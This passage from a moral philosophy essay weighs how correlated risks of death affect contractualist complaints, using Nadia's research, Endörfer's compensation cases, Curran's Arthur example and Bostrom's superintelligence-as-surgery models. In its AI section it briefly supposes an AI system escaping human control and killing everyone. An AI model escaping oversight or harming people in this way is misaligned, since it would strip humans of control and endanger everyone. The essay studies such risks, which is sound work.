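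On Finneron-Burns's account, the way humanity ends therefore matters. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody was distressed by the result, it is hard to see who could complain. In the world of the novel, people could object to their despair but not to an early death. In a sudden catastrophe, each person could object to being killed, but she could make the same objection if she were the only victim.

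Excluding people who would never be born is more controversial. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) suggest that merely possible people could have a claim to exist. They are replying to Finneron-Burns and Frick, who assume that such people cannot be harmed by their non-existence and so have no such claim.

Even so, correlation would not strengthen the claim of any particular possible person. Suppose Ann and Ben will have a daughter if both survive this year, and each has a one in a million risk of dying during it. If the risks are independent, the chance that their daughter will never exist is about two in a million. If Ann and Ben would only die together, the chance is one in a million. A risk of universal catastrophe reduces the expected number of people who will ever live far more than independent risks of the same size do, but that number is a total across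 people, like the expected number of deaths.

### What a common death removes

Other people's deaths can still affect how much a living person stands to lose. Many people would say that dying with one's child is worse than dying alone, and they may be right. But this doesn't show that a parent has a stronger complaint about a shared risk, because her child could also die if their risks were independent. To isolate the effect of correlation, we have to hold both the parent's risk and the child's risk fixed.

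Suppose Nadia is a cancer researcher with a young son, and everyone in the world has the same small risk of death, p. Nadia would lose 10 if she died. She would lose 3 if her son died early, even if she never learned of it, because she cares about him and not only about her own experiences. If she outlived him, she would lose another 3 through grief. Some egalitarians would add a loss, which we can set at 1, if she died while others lived on. Let k be what she would lose if nobody were left to continue her research.

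| Part of Nadia's expected loss | Independent risks | Everyone or no one dies |
|---|---|---|
| Her own death | 10p | 10p |
| Her son's early death | 3p | 3p |
| Her grief for him | 3p | 0 |
| Being worse off than survivors | 1p | 0 |
| The end of her research | 0 | kp |
| Total | 17p | (13 + k)p |

(The column for independent risks ignores the chance that Nadia and her son both die in separate accidents, which is minute when p is small.)

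Her son's death counts equally in both columns, so it gives her no reason to prefer either pattern. But the prospect of grief gives her a reason to prefer that they live or die together, since she would not be left to mourn him. Scheffler makes a similar observation about ordinary deaths. If we die before the people we love, we avoid losing them one by one, which he wryly calls "the efficient organization of personal disaster".

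The research works differently because if one colleague dies, another can take over the experiments, so no single death does the project much harm. It ends only if nearly everyone who could continue it dies. The chance of this is practically zero if the risks are independent, but p if everyone shares the same fate. The same is true of a tradition that Nadia has helped to keep alive, and of her wish that somebody will remember her, since any of several friends could do so. Scheffler thinks it comforts us that people we care about will outlive us, because we can then imagine the future as a party we had to leave early instead of a gathering of strangers.

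On these numbers, Nadia has a stronger complaint about the shared risk if k is greater than 4. The threshold would be lower for someone with no close family and higher for someone with several children. A person who cares little about what happens after her death may have a k of almost zero, and she then has a weaker complaint about the shared risk. So dying together can strengthen or weaken a person's complaint, and Scheffler's argument does not show which is more common.

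The effect is also small compared with that of probability. Suppose the shared risk is one in a million and the end of her research would be as bad for Nadia as her own death, so that k is 10. Her complaint is then 0.000023, compared with 0.000017 under independent risks. For her complaint to outweigh Bob Johnson's complaint of 2 about losing a leg, k would have to be almost two million. The additional loss might settle a choice between two risks of about the same size, but it can't compensate for a very low probability.

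Distress about the danger is an exception, because people can suffer it whether or not the catastrophe occurs. If Nadia gives up a career she loves because she believes humanity has no future, she has already lost something, and we don't discount that loss by the chance of the catastrophe. Her complaint depends on her beliefs, so a false rumour of extinction could cause the same distress, and a real but unnoticed danger would cause none.

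### Risks produced by a whole system

A person may also object to how others impose a risk on her, apart from what she would lose if it materialised. In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2015), Aaron James argues that systemic risks such as financial collapse and ecological calamity have a moral significance of their own. Imposing them can be unjust even if no harm follows, and even if nobody in particular is to blame. James explains both points by a collective responsibility to take due care. He thinks this responsibility arguably rules out deciding by total costs and benefits alone and requires a kind of precautionary attitude.

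*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a response to James, defines systemic risks as the product of many interconnected acts, each of which is not wrong and contributes only negligibly. On James's account of fairness, we must take the reasonable precautions available so that the activity's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for each person it exposes to risk.

None of this requires people to live or die together. A review of James's article, on the legal website Jotwell, begins with Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that tort law grew out of isolated wrongs, while the courts of his day mostly dealt with injuries from businesses such as railways and factories. The review treats these business injuries as one kind of systemic risk, yet most railway and factory accidents injure a few people at a time.

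Suppose a rail network gives each of a million passengers a one in 100,000 risk of death every year. In one version, the deaths come from separate accidents, about ten a year. In the other, a single signalling failure would kill all million passengers at once. Better equipment would halve the risk in either version and cost each passenger only a few pence. If the operators don't install it, each passenger has the same complaint in both versions, because the equipment would have reduced her risk by the same amount at the same price.

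Correlation makes one part of James's view more important. With separate accidents, there will be victims every year, so people who recognise only complaints about actual harm will have many complaints to consider. With the single failure, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the network will run for a century without killing anyone. James can say that the network still wronged its passengers throughout that time. This gives them a complaint they might otherwise have lacked, but that complaint is no stronger than it would be if their risks were independent.

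Systemic risks are also hard to predict, because interactions have larger effects in larger systems. The operators may not know whether their precautions are adequate, which is a reason for more caution. But the same reason would apply to a new drug whose side effects nobody understood, even if the risks to its users were independent of one another.

### When nobody can pay

Precautions reduce the chance of harm, and compensation can make a harm less bad for its victims. The law often relies on compensation when it permits a dangerous activity. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims should be compensated.

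He discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Debris from an aeroplane hits him and he loses an arm. Ten million people live under such flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million risk of an injury like his. Suppose $500,000 would compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay this to each victim, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more.

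Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents for each person, so an ex ante contractualist who assumes that people are neutral about risk has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were a dollar, she would have to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after his injury, that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

An ex ante contractualist could reply that people would worry about becoming uncompensated victims. Endörfer answers that the airlines could add a little to the advance payment to compensate people for this worry. He also doesn't think it is enough to appeal to a general duty to help people in need. If that duty is generous enough to restore Jeb's position, the ex post view can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, it leaves Jeb much worse off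 than he needs to be.

Endörfer's objection doesn't depend on correlation. It would be just as callous to give Jeb 50 cents and nothing more if he were the only person under the flight path, or if a single fault could injure all ten million people on the same day.

Correlation affects whether the airlines could pay compensation. If the injuries are independent, we expect about ten. A fund of $10 million covers twenty and has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of falling short. If one fault injured everybody, the victims would need $5 trillion, and the same fund would give each of them a dollar. Each person's complaint would then be stronger than under independent risks, because she could no longer expect adequate compensation. Endörfer recognises that those who would have to pay can also object, and he thinks ex post contractualism will tend to prohibit the activity when compensation is too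 expensive.

Death is different because, on Endörfer's view, nobody can compensate the victim, whether she dies alone or with others. An airline might still pay her family. Scheffler notes that wills and bequests matter to us partly because they let us go on helping the people we care about after we die, and a parent might value the airline's payment for the same reason. After a universal catastrophe, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. But there would also be no orphans who needed it, and the table already includes the death of Nadia's son. The loss of compensation therefore adds little to Nadia's complaint.

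The charge of callousness doesn't apply after a universal catastrophe either, because nobody would be left for us to refuse to help. Compensation would have to be paid in advance, as in the 50-cent scheme. This does not yet justify the risk on the ex post view, which, as Endörfer defends it, can forbid activities that foreseeably kill people whom nobody can compensate.

But Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if the chance that at least one person will suffer it is near one. He says the chance is near one when each of n people has a risk of roughly 1/n, though it was only 63 per cent in Guns and almost zero in Gas. A fault with a one in a million chance of killing all ten million people under the flight paths would cause ten deaths on average, yet the deaths would not be foreseeable in his sense. If a harm is not foreseeable, he allows ex post contractualists to discount it by its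 improbability, so they need not forbid the flights even though they could never compensate the dead.

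## How correlated is the risk from AI?

Risks of death from AI could be largely independent, as in Guns, or highly correlated, as in Gas. Whether a chatbot gives one patient bad advice about her medicine has little to do with whether a stranger gets bad advice too, so their risks are nearly independent. If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, their risks would be perfectly correlated. Unlike in Gas, nobody would be living safely outside the danger zone, as Bob Johnson does.

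### Who would die?

Even accidents become correlated when many people rely on the same software, because every copy has the same flaws. Suppose ten thousand hospitals use one AI system to set drug doses. Occasional random errors would kill a few patients in different hospitals each year, but a faulty update that made the system give every patient an overdose on the same morning could kill thousands at once.

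Misuse and conflict could kill on a much larger scale without killing everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers the dangers AI might create shortly before anyone deploys superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI could control huge swarms of drones, help more people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival states until they go to war. These deaths would be correlated, but unevenly. A virus spreads between people who meet, so a person's risk would be more closely correlated with a neighbour's than with that of someone on another continent.

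Fears of extinction mostly concern superintelligence itself. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, treats an AI catastrophe as all or nothing, or close to it, but Bostrom thinks it far from certain that every human would die if someone deployed a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously. As Bostrom reports, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, a view they defend in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By contrast, *If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper from the think tank Rethink Priorities by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, notes that many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI in the next several decades are quite low. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation.) In his 2026 paper, Bostrom does not commit to a figure but considers starting risks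 from 1 to 99 per cent.

People often express the risk from AI as a single number, P(doom). Bostrom uses it for the probability that AI causes human extinction. A footnote adds that it could more generally stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". On that reading, a P(doom) of 1 per cent could mean a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of one person in a hundred.

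### One per cent in three forms

Suppose that a catastrophe happens with probability q and kills a randomly chosen fraction f of the population. Each person's risk of death is then

p = qf

Somebody dies whenever the catastrophe happens, so the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, dies with probability q = p/f. For the same individual risk p, this probability is higher when a smaller fraction f of people dies.

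We can apply this to a world of eight billion people who each have a 1 per cent risk of death. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and death again counts as a loss of 10.

| | Everyone dies | A tenth die | A hundredth die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe (q) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 800 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
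| Each person's risk (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each person's ex ante complaint | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst-off person's ex post complaint | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The last row, which follows Ex Post Discounting, varies a hundredfold, although the expected number of deaths stays the same. If complaints are never added together, the certain death of 80 million people outweighs Bob's complaint of 2 about his leg, but a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies does not.

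The fraction f also measures how correlated the risks are. If a woman learns that the catastrophe has killed her neighbour, her own risk, initially 1 per cent, becomes f. That is 100 per cent in the first column, 10 per cent in the second and still 1 per cent in the third. The third column is therefore almost the same as independent risks. If eight billion people each had an independent 1 per cent risk, the toll would average 80 million, with a standard deviation of only about 8,900.

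AI might threaten all three kinds of disaster. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance that it kills everyone, a 3 per cent chance that it kills a tenth of humanity and a 50 per cent chance that it kills a hundredth, and that at most one of these will happen. Each person's risk is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 1 per cent. Eliminating the risk of extinction would reduce everyone's risk by a fifth. But the chance that somebody dies would fall only from 53.2 to 53 per cent, so the worst-off person's complaint would hardly change, from 5.32 to 5.30. Eliminating the risk of the smallest disaster would halve everyone's risk and reduce that complaint to 0.32. Anyone who looks only at the strongest ex post complaint would therefore have almost no reason to work on preventing extinction until the smaller disasters were under control, even if that were much cheaper.

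### When the victims are not a random sample

In these examples, who dies depends only on chance. In a real catastrophe, some people would probably be safer than others. A rich family might be able to leave a dangerous city, for example, and a frail person might die of an infection that her neighbours survive.

Suppose the catastrophe in the middle column would kill 15 per cent of the poorer half of the world and 5 per cent of the richer half. It would still kill a tenth of humanity, and the expected death toll would still be 80 million. But a poor person's risk would now be 1.5 per cent and a rich person's 0.5 per cent, so their ex ante complaints would be 0.15 and 0.05. The worst-off person's ex post complaint would still be 1, because the chance that somebody dies would not have changed.

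Such differences cannot arise if the catastrophe kills everyone (f = 1), because everyone's risk is then q. Smaller catastrophes allow more unequal risks. If a hundredth of humanity is certain to die, and everyone knows that the victims will be the inhabitants of one particular region, each inhabitant has an ex ante complaint of 10, which is a hundred times as strong as anyone's complaint about a 1 per cent risk of extinction. An ex ante contractualist would then distinguish these two disasters as sharply as an ex post contractualist does. She is indifferent to correlation only when each person's own risk stays the same, and a smaller disaster may well change those risks too.

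When people differ in age, the person at higher risk can have the weaker complaint. Suppose a catastrophe gives the seventy-year-old woman from the earlier example a 1.5 per cent risk of death and the ten-year-old girl a 0.5 per cent risk. The woman has ten years to lose and the girl seventy, so their expected losses are 0.15 and 0.35 years. If a threat of extinction instead gave each of them a 1 per cent risk, their expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.7 years, and the gap between their complaints would be much wider.

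### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Whether a small risk to many people can outweigh a few certain deaths matters a lot for AI policy. Curran tests this with the case of Arthur, a philanthropist who can fund either a medical treatment or research into AI security. The treatment will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. The research would protect a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. Arthur's donation would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

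Ex ante, each citizen's complaint against funding the treatment is 10 × 0.0000005, or 0.000005, while each patient's complaint against funding the research is almost 10. If complaints can never be added, Arthur must treat the patients. If they can be added, the citizens' complaints total 500 and the patients' about 100.

Limited aggregation allows the citizens to combine their complaints only if a tiny risk of death is relevant to a nearly certain one. Curran denies that it is. She proposes that a complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly protect herself instead of sparing somebody else the greater harm. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and nobody else is there to help. Crossing gives him a tiny risk of death, but he would be wrong not to cross. Curran argues that because Harry may not put his own tiny risk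 before the child's life, a citizen's tiny risk is not relevant to a patient's death.

But Harry is only one person. Lazar suggests that a person may have to give something up for a group, even if not for any single member of it. If so, we can agree about Harry and still side with the citizens. Francis would also resist Curran's step, because he thinks whether a person's complaint stays relevant depends on the worst harm she might suffer.

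If the citizens' risks are independent, an ex post contractualist can support their claims by counting the people who will actually die. Arthur could expect about a hundred deaths without the research and fifty with it, and he could tell the ten patients that treating them would leave about fifty other people to die whom the research would have saved. But if a single catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens, there is no outcome in which fifty die. Arthur is almost certain that no citizen will die whatever he does, so by choosing the research he would be letting ten patients die without expecting to save anyone. Each citizen's ex post complaint is the same 0.000005 as before, and Curran thinks that counting such complaints would be disrespectful to the patients.

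Curran therefore rejects Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. She thinks an expected number of deaths matters only insofar as it indicates what we can expect to happen, and so what we can say to the people we fail to help. She also rejects settling which complaints are relevant before discounting them, because one islander's minute risk of death from a falling plane could then rule out a new flight path, however much time it saved passengers.

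Her ex post argument depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose that the AI catastrophe would kill only 500 of the 100 million people, chosen at random, and that the research lowers its probability from 20 to 10 per cent. Each citizen's risk again falls from one in a million to five in ten million, and the research again saves 50 lives in expectation. But the 500 worst-off citizens now each have a complaint of 1. If a complaint is relevant when it is at least a tenth as strong as the one it competes with, their complaints are just strong enough to count, and they add up to 500, compared with 100 for the patients. An ex post contractualist who accepts this threshold would fund research on small AI disasters but not equally effective research on a large one.

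### Which steps apply to people alive now?

Curran argues against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. The 100 million citizens in the example stand in for those people but are already alive, so most of the argument applies directly to people today. Neither Harry's duty to the child nor the difference between one catastrophe and many separate deaths depends on when the victims live. We can also set aside whether people who do not yet exist can have complaints and whether our choices will affect who comes to exist.

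Curran thinks that people in the far future have weak complaints mainly because we cannot reliably influence what happens to them, however great the danger. This step does not carry over to people alive now, because the relevant period for them is the next few decades, and it is an open question how far we can reduce the risk from AI in that time. If a government could lower everyone's risk from 10 to 5 per cent, each person would have a complaint of 0.5 against inaction, which is 100,000 times as strong as a citizen's complaint in Arthur's case.

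Complaints also depend on who makes the choice. Arthur did not create the danger, so the citizens can object only to losing the small reduction in risk that his money would bring. If a company's system adds one percentage point to everyone's risk, each person can object to the full increase. Each person's complaint against the company is 0.1, even if no donor could lower the risk by more than a millionth.

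In a separate chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran admits that her argument has an awkward consequence for people alive today. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save Donald, a dying patient in a faraway city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet her argument implies that both ex ante and ex post contractualists must treat Donald. Curran finds this hard to accept because governments seem to have a duty to deal with natural disasters.

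She suggests two ways for an ex post contractualist to defend the project. The government could assess a whole programme instead of each project separately. If it protected 2,000 cities with independent volcanoes like this one, it would have a 63 per cent chance of saving at least one city's inhabitants from an eruption. It could also consider a longer period, since a volcano that is unlikely to erupt soon may well erupt eventually, and a reliable evacuation plan would then save lives. Curran doubts that either defence works for global catastrophes in the far future. Each measure against them changes the probabilities so little that we would need impractically many before we could expect one to succeed.

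The first defence suits AI accidents better than extinction. A programme that regulates AI in thousands of hospitals, cars and power stations is practically certain to save somebody. There aren't thousands of separate extinctions to prevent, but a government can still assess all its safeguards against extinction together. If they reduce the risk from 10 to 1 per cent, the worst-off person's complaint against doing without them is 0.9. That is much stronger than her complaint against losing any single safeguard, but still less than a tenth of Donald's.

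### Malaria nets or AI safety

Rethink Priorities compares preventing extinction with distributing bed nets against malaria, a cheap and well-tested way of saving lives. Fischer and his co-author assume ex ante contractualism, so correlation plays no part in their argument. They imagine that Amy has a 50 per cent risk of dying within the next hour and that 200 other people each have a 1 per cent risk. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation, and helping Amy would prevent only half a death, but they think Amy's complaint probably outweighs all the others because each of theirs is much weaker.

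They argue that bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by far more than work against extinction reduces anyone's. For people alive now, this argument depends partly on the probability of extinction. They note that Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million, so even complete protection would reduce each person's risk of death very little.

The risk from AI is the most serious objection to their argument, and they largely concede it. They agree that work on AI beats work on poverty, even under contractualism, if extinction is likely enough and we can reduce its probability enough. But they doubt that most people should accept both conditions, because many estimates of the risk are low and people commonly assume that efforts to prevent extinction might reduce its probability by one in ten thousand.

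The comparison is closer than the one between Arthur's patients and the 100 million citizens, because a donor who buys bed nets slightly reduces the risk to each member of a large group, as Fischer and his co-author acknowledge. She does not save children who would otherwise certainly die. Suppose a net lowers a child's risk of death by one in 500, which gives the child a complaint of 0.02. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand gives everyone a complaint of 0.001, so the comparison favors buying nets.

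Without aggregation, work on AI would have to lower the risk by more than one in 500 to take priority over bed nets. With limited aggregation, a much smaller reduction might be enough. If complaints can be added up when they are at least a tenth as strong as the child's, eight billion people could combine theirs at a reduction of one in 5,000, which is only twice the reduction the report mentions. A contractualist who accepts some aggregation could therefore change her mind about bed nets after a modest change in her estimates, but no such change would affect her view of Arthur's patients.

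### Superintelligence as surgery

None of these comparisons includes any benefit from AI itself. Bostrom includes such a benefit, and he deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

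In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. A successful one gives us medicine that keeps everybody's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the risk of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

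This does not mean that Bostrom recommends launching at a 97 per cent risk. In his next model, AI becomes safer while we wait, but people go on dying. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it is best to wait a little over nine years and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. Later versions add impatience, better lives after the launch, the diminishing value of extra years, and the assumption that researchers will make safety progress fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of these versions, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

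If Bostrom's figures are right, an ex ante contractualist might find that most people have no complaint about a substantial risk of extinction, because each person's expected benefit is larger than her expected loss. Unlike the Californians in Gas, the people who bear the risk also stand to gain from it. They are more like Cathy, the teenager whose parent gambles on the suburb for her sake. Egalitarians who accept gambles in which everyone shares a fate have a reason to accept this one.

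But people who face the same risk and will live or die together can still have different prospects. In the version where success adds 20 years, suppose the risk of failure is 30 per cent. If the launch goes ahead, a woman with 10 years left has an expected 0.7 × 30, or 21 years, so she gains 11. A girl with 70 years left has an expected 0.7 × 90, or 63 years, so she loses 7. Somebody with the average 40 years left gains 2. A planner who considered only the average person would approve the launch and overlook the girl's complaint.

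Bostrom recognises this conflict. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose or can't wait as long. Giving priority to the worse off therefore tends to favour an earlier launch in his models. He also notes that the benefits might go disproportionately to the country that leads AI development and to those who take part in a successful launch. If only the richest tenth of the world received the new medicine, everyone else would be in the Californians' position, risking their lives for other people's benefit.

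### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but only for those already alive, and he thinks the effects of caring for older and younger relatives roughly cancel out. As with Nadia's research, a contractualist can count the loss of future generations only as far as it makes a living person's own life go worse.

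Haggstrom also doubts that most people have the preferences the models assume. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but if it is right, Bostrom's models may overstate the expected benefit that people could weigh against the danger. Diminishing returns to longer life make Bostrom's recommendations more cautious, but not nearly as cautious as Haggstrom's guess would require. Haggstrom thinks that overruling people's preferences to increase their life expectancy would be unacceptably paternalistic.

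His other objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Haggstrom admits may be too much to ask, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would not satisfy a contractualist, because a girl with 70 years left would still have her complaint however people with 10 or 40 years left voted. Her refusal would not settle the matter either, because she would have to consider what people who are dying now would lose by waiting.

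One critic in an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it to support faster development. The reply was that a view concerned only with existing people can be worth studying even if it is not correct as a whole, because it could be part of a more plausible theory. Bostrom also warns in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

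Some readers also objected to the footnote that defines P(doom) as an expected fraction. On that definition, the simplest model does not distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives, though hardly anybody would compare the second to surgery.

The difference is easier to see with a lower risk. Suppose one launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity. In both cases, each person has a 90 per cent chance of living for another 1,400 years. An ex ante contractualist who considers only these prospects has no reason to prefer either launch. But under Ex Post Discounting, the worst-off person's complaint about dying is ten times as strong against the second launch as against the first, and an egalitarian can object that 800 million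 people would die while everyone else gained centuries of life. In the first launch, as in surgery, anyone who would die if it failed would benefit if it succeeded. The comparison with surgery therefore works best if a failed launch would kill everyone, which Bostrom thinks is far from certain.
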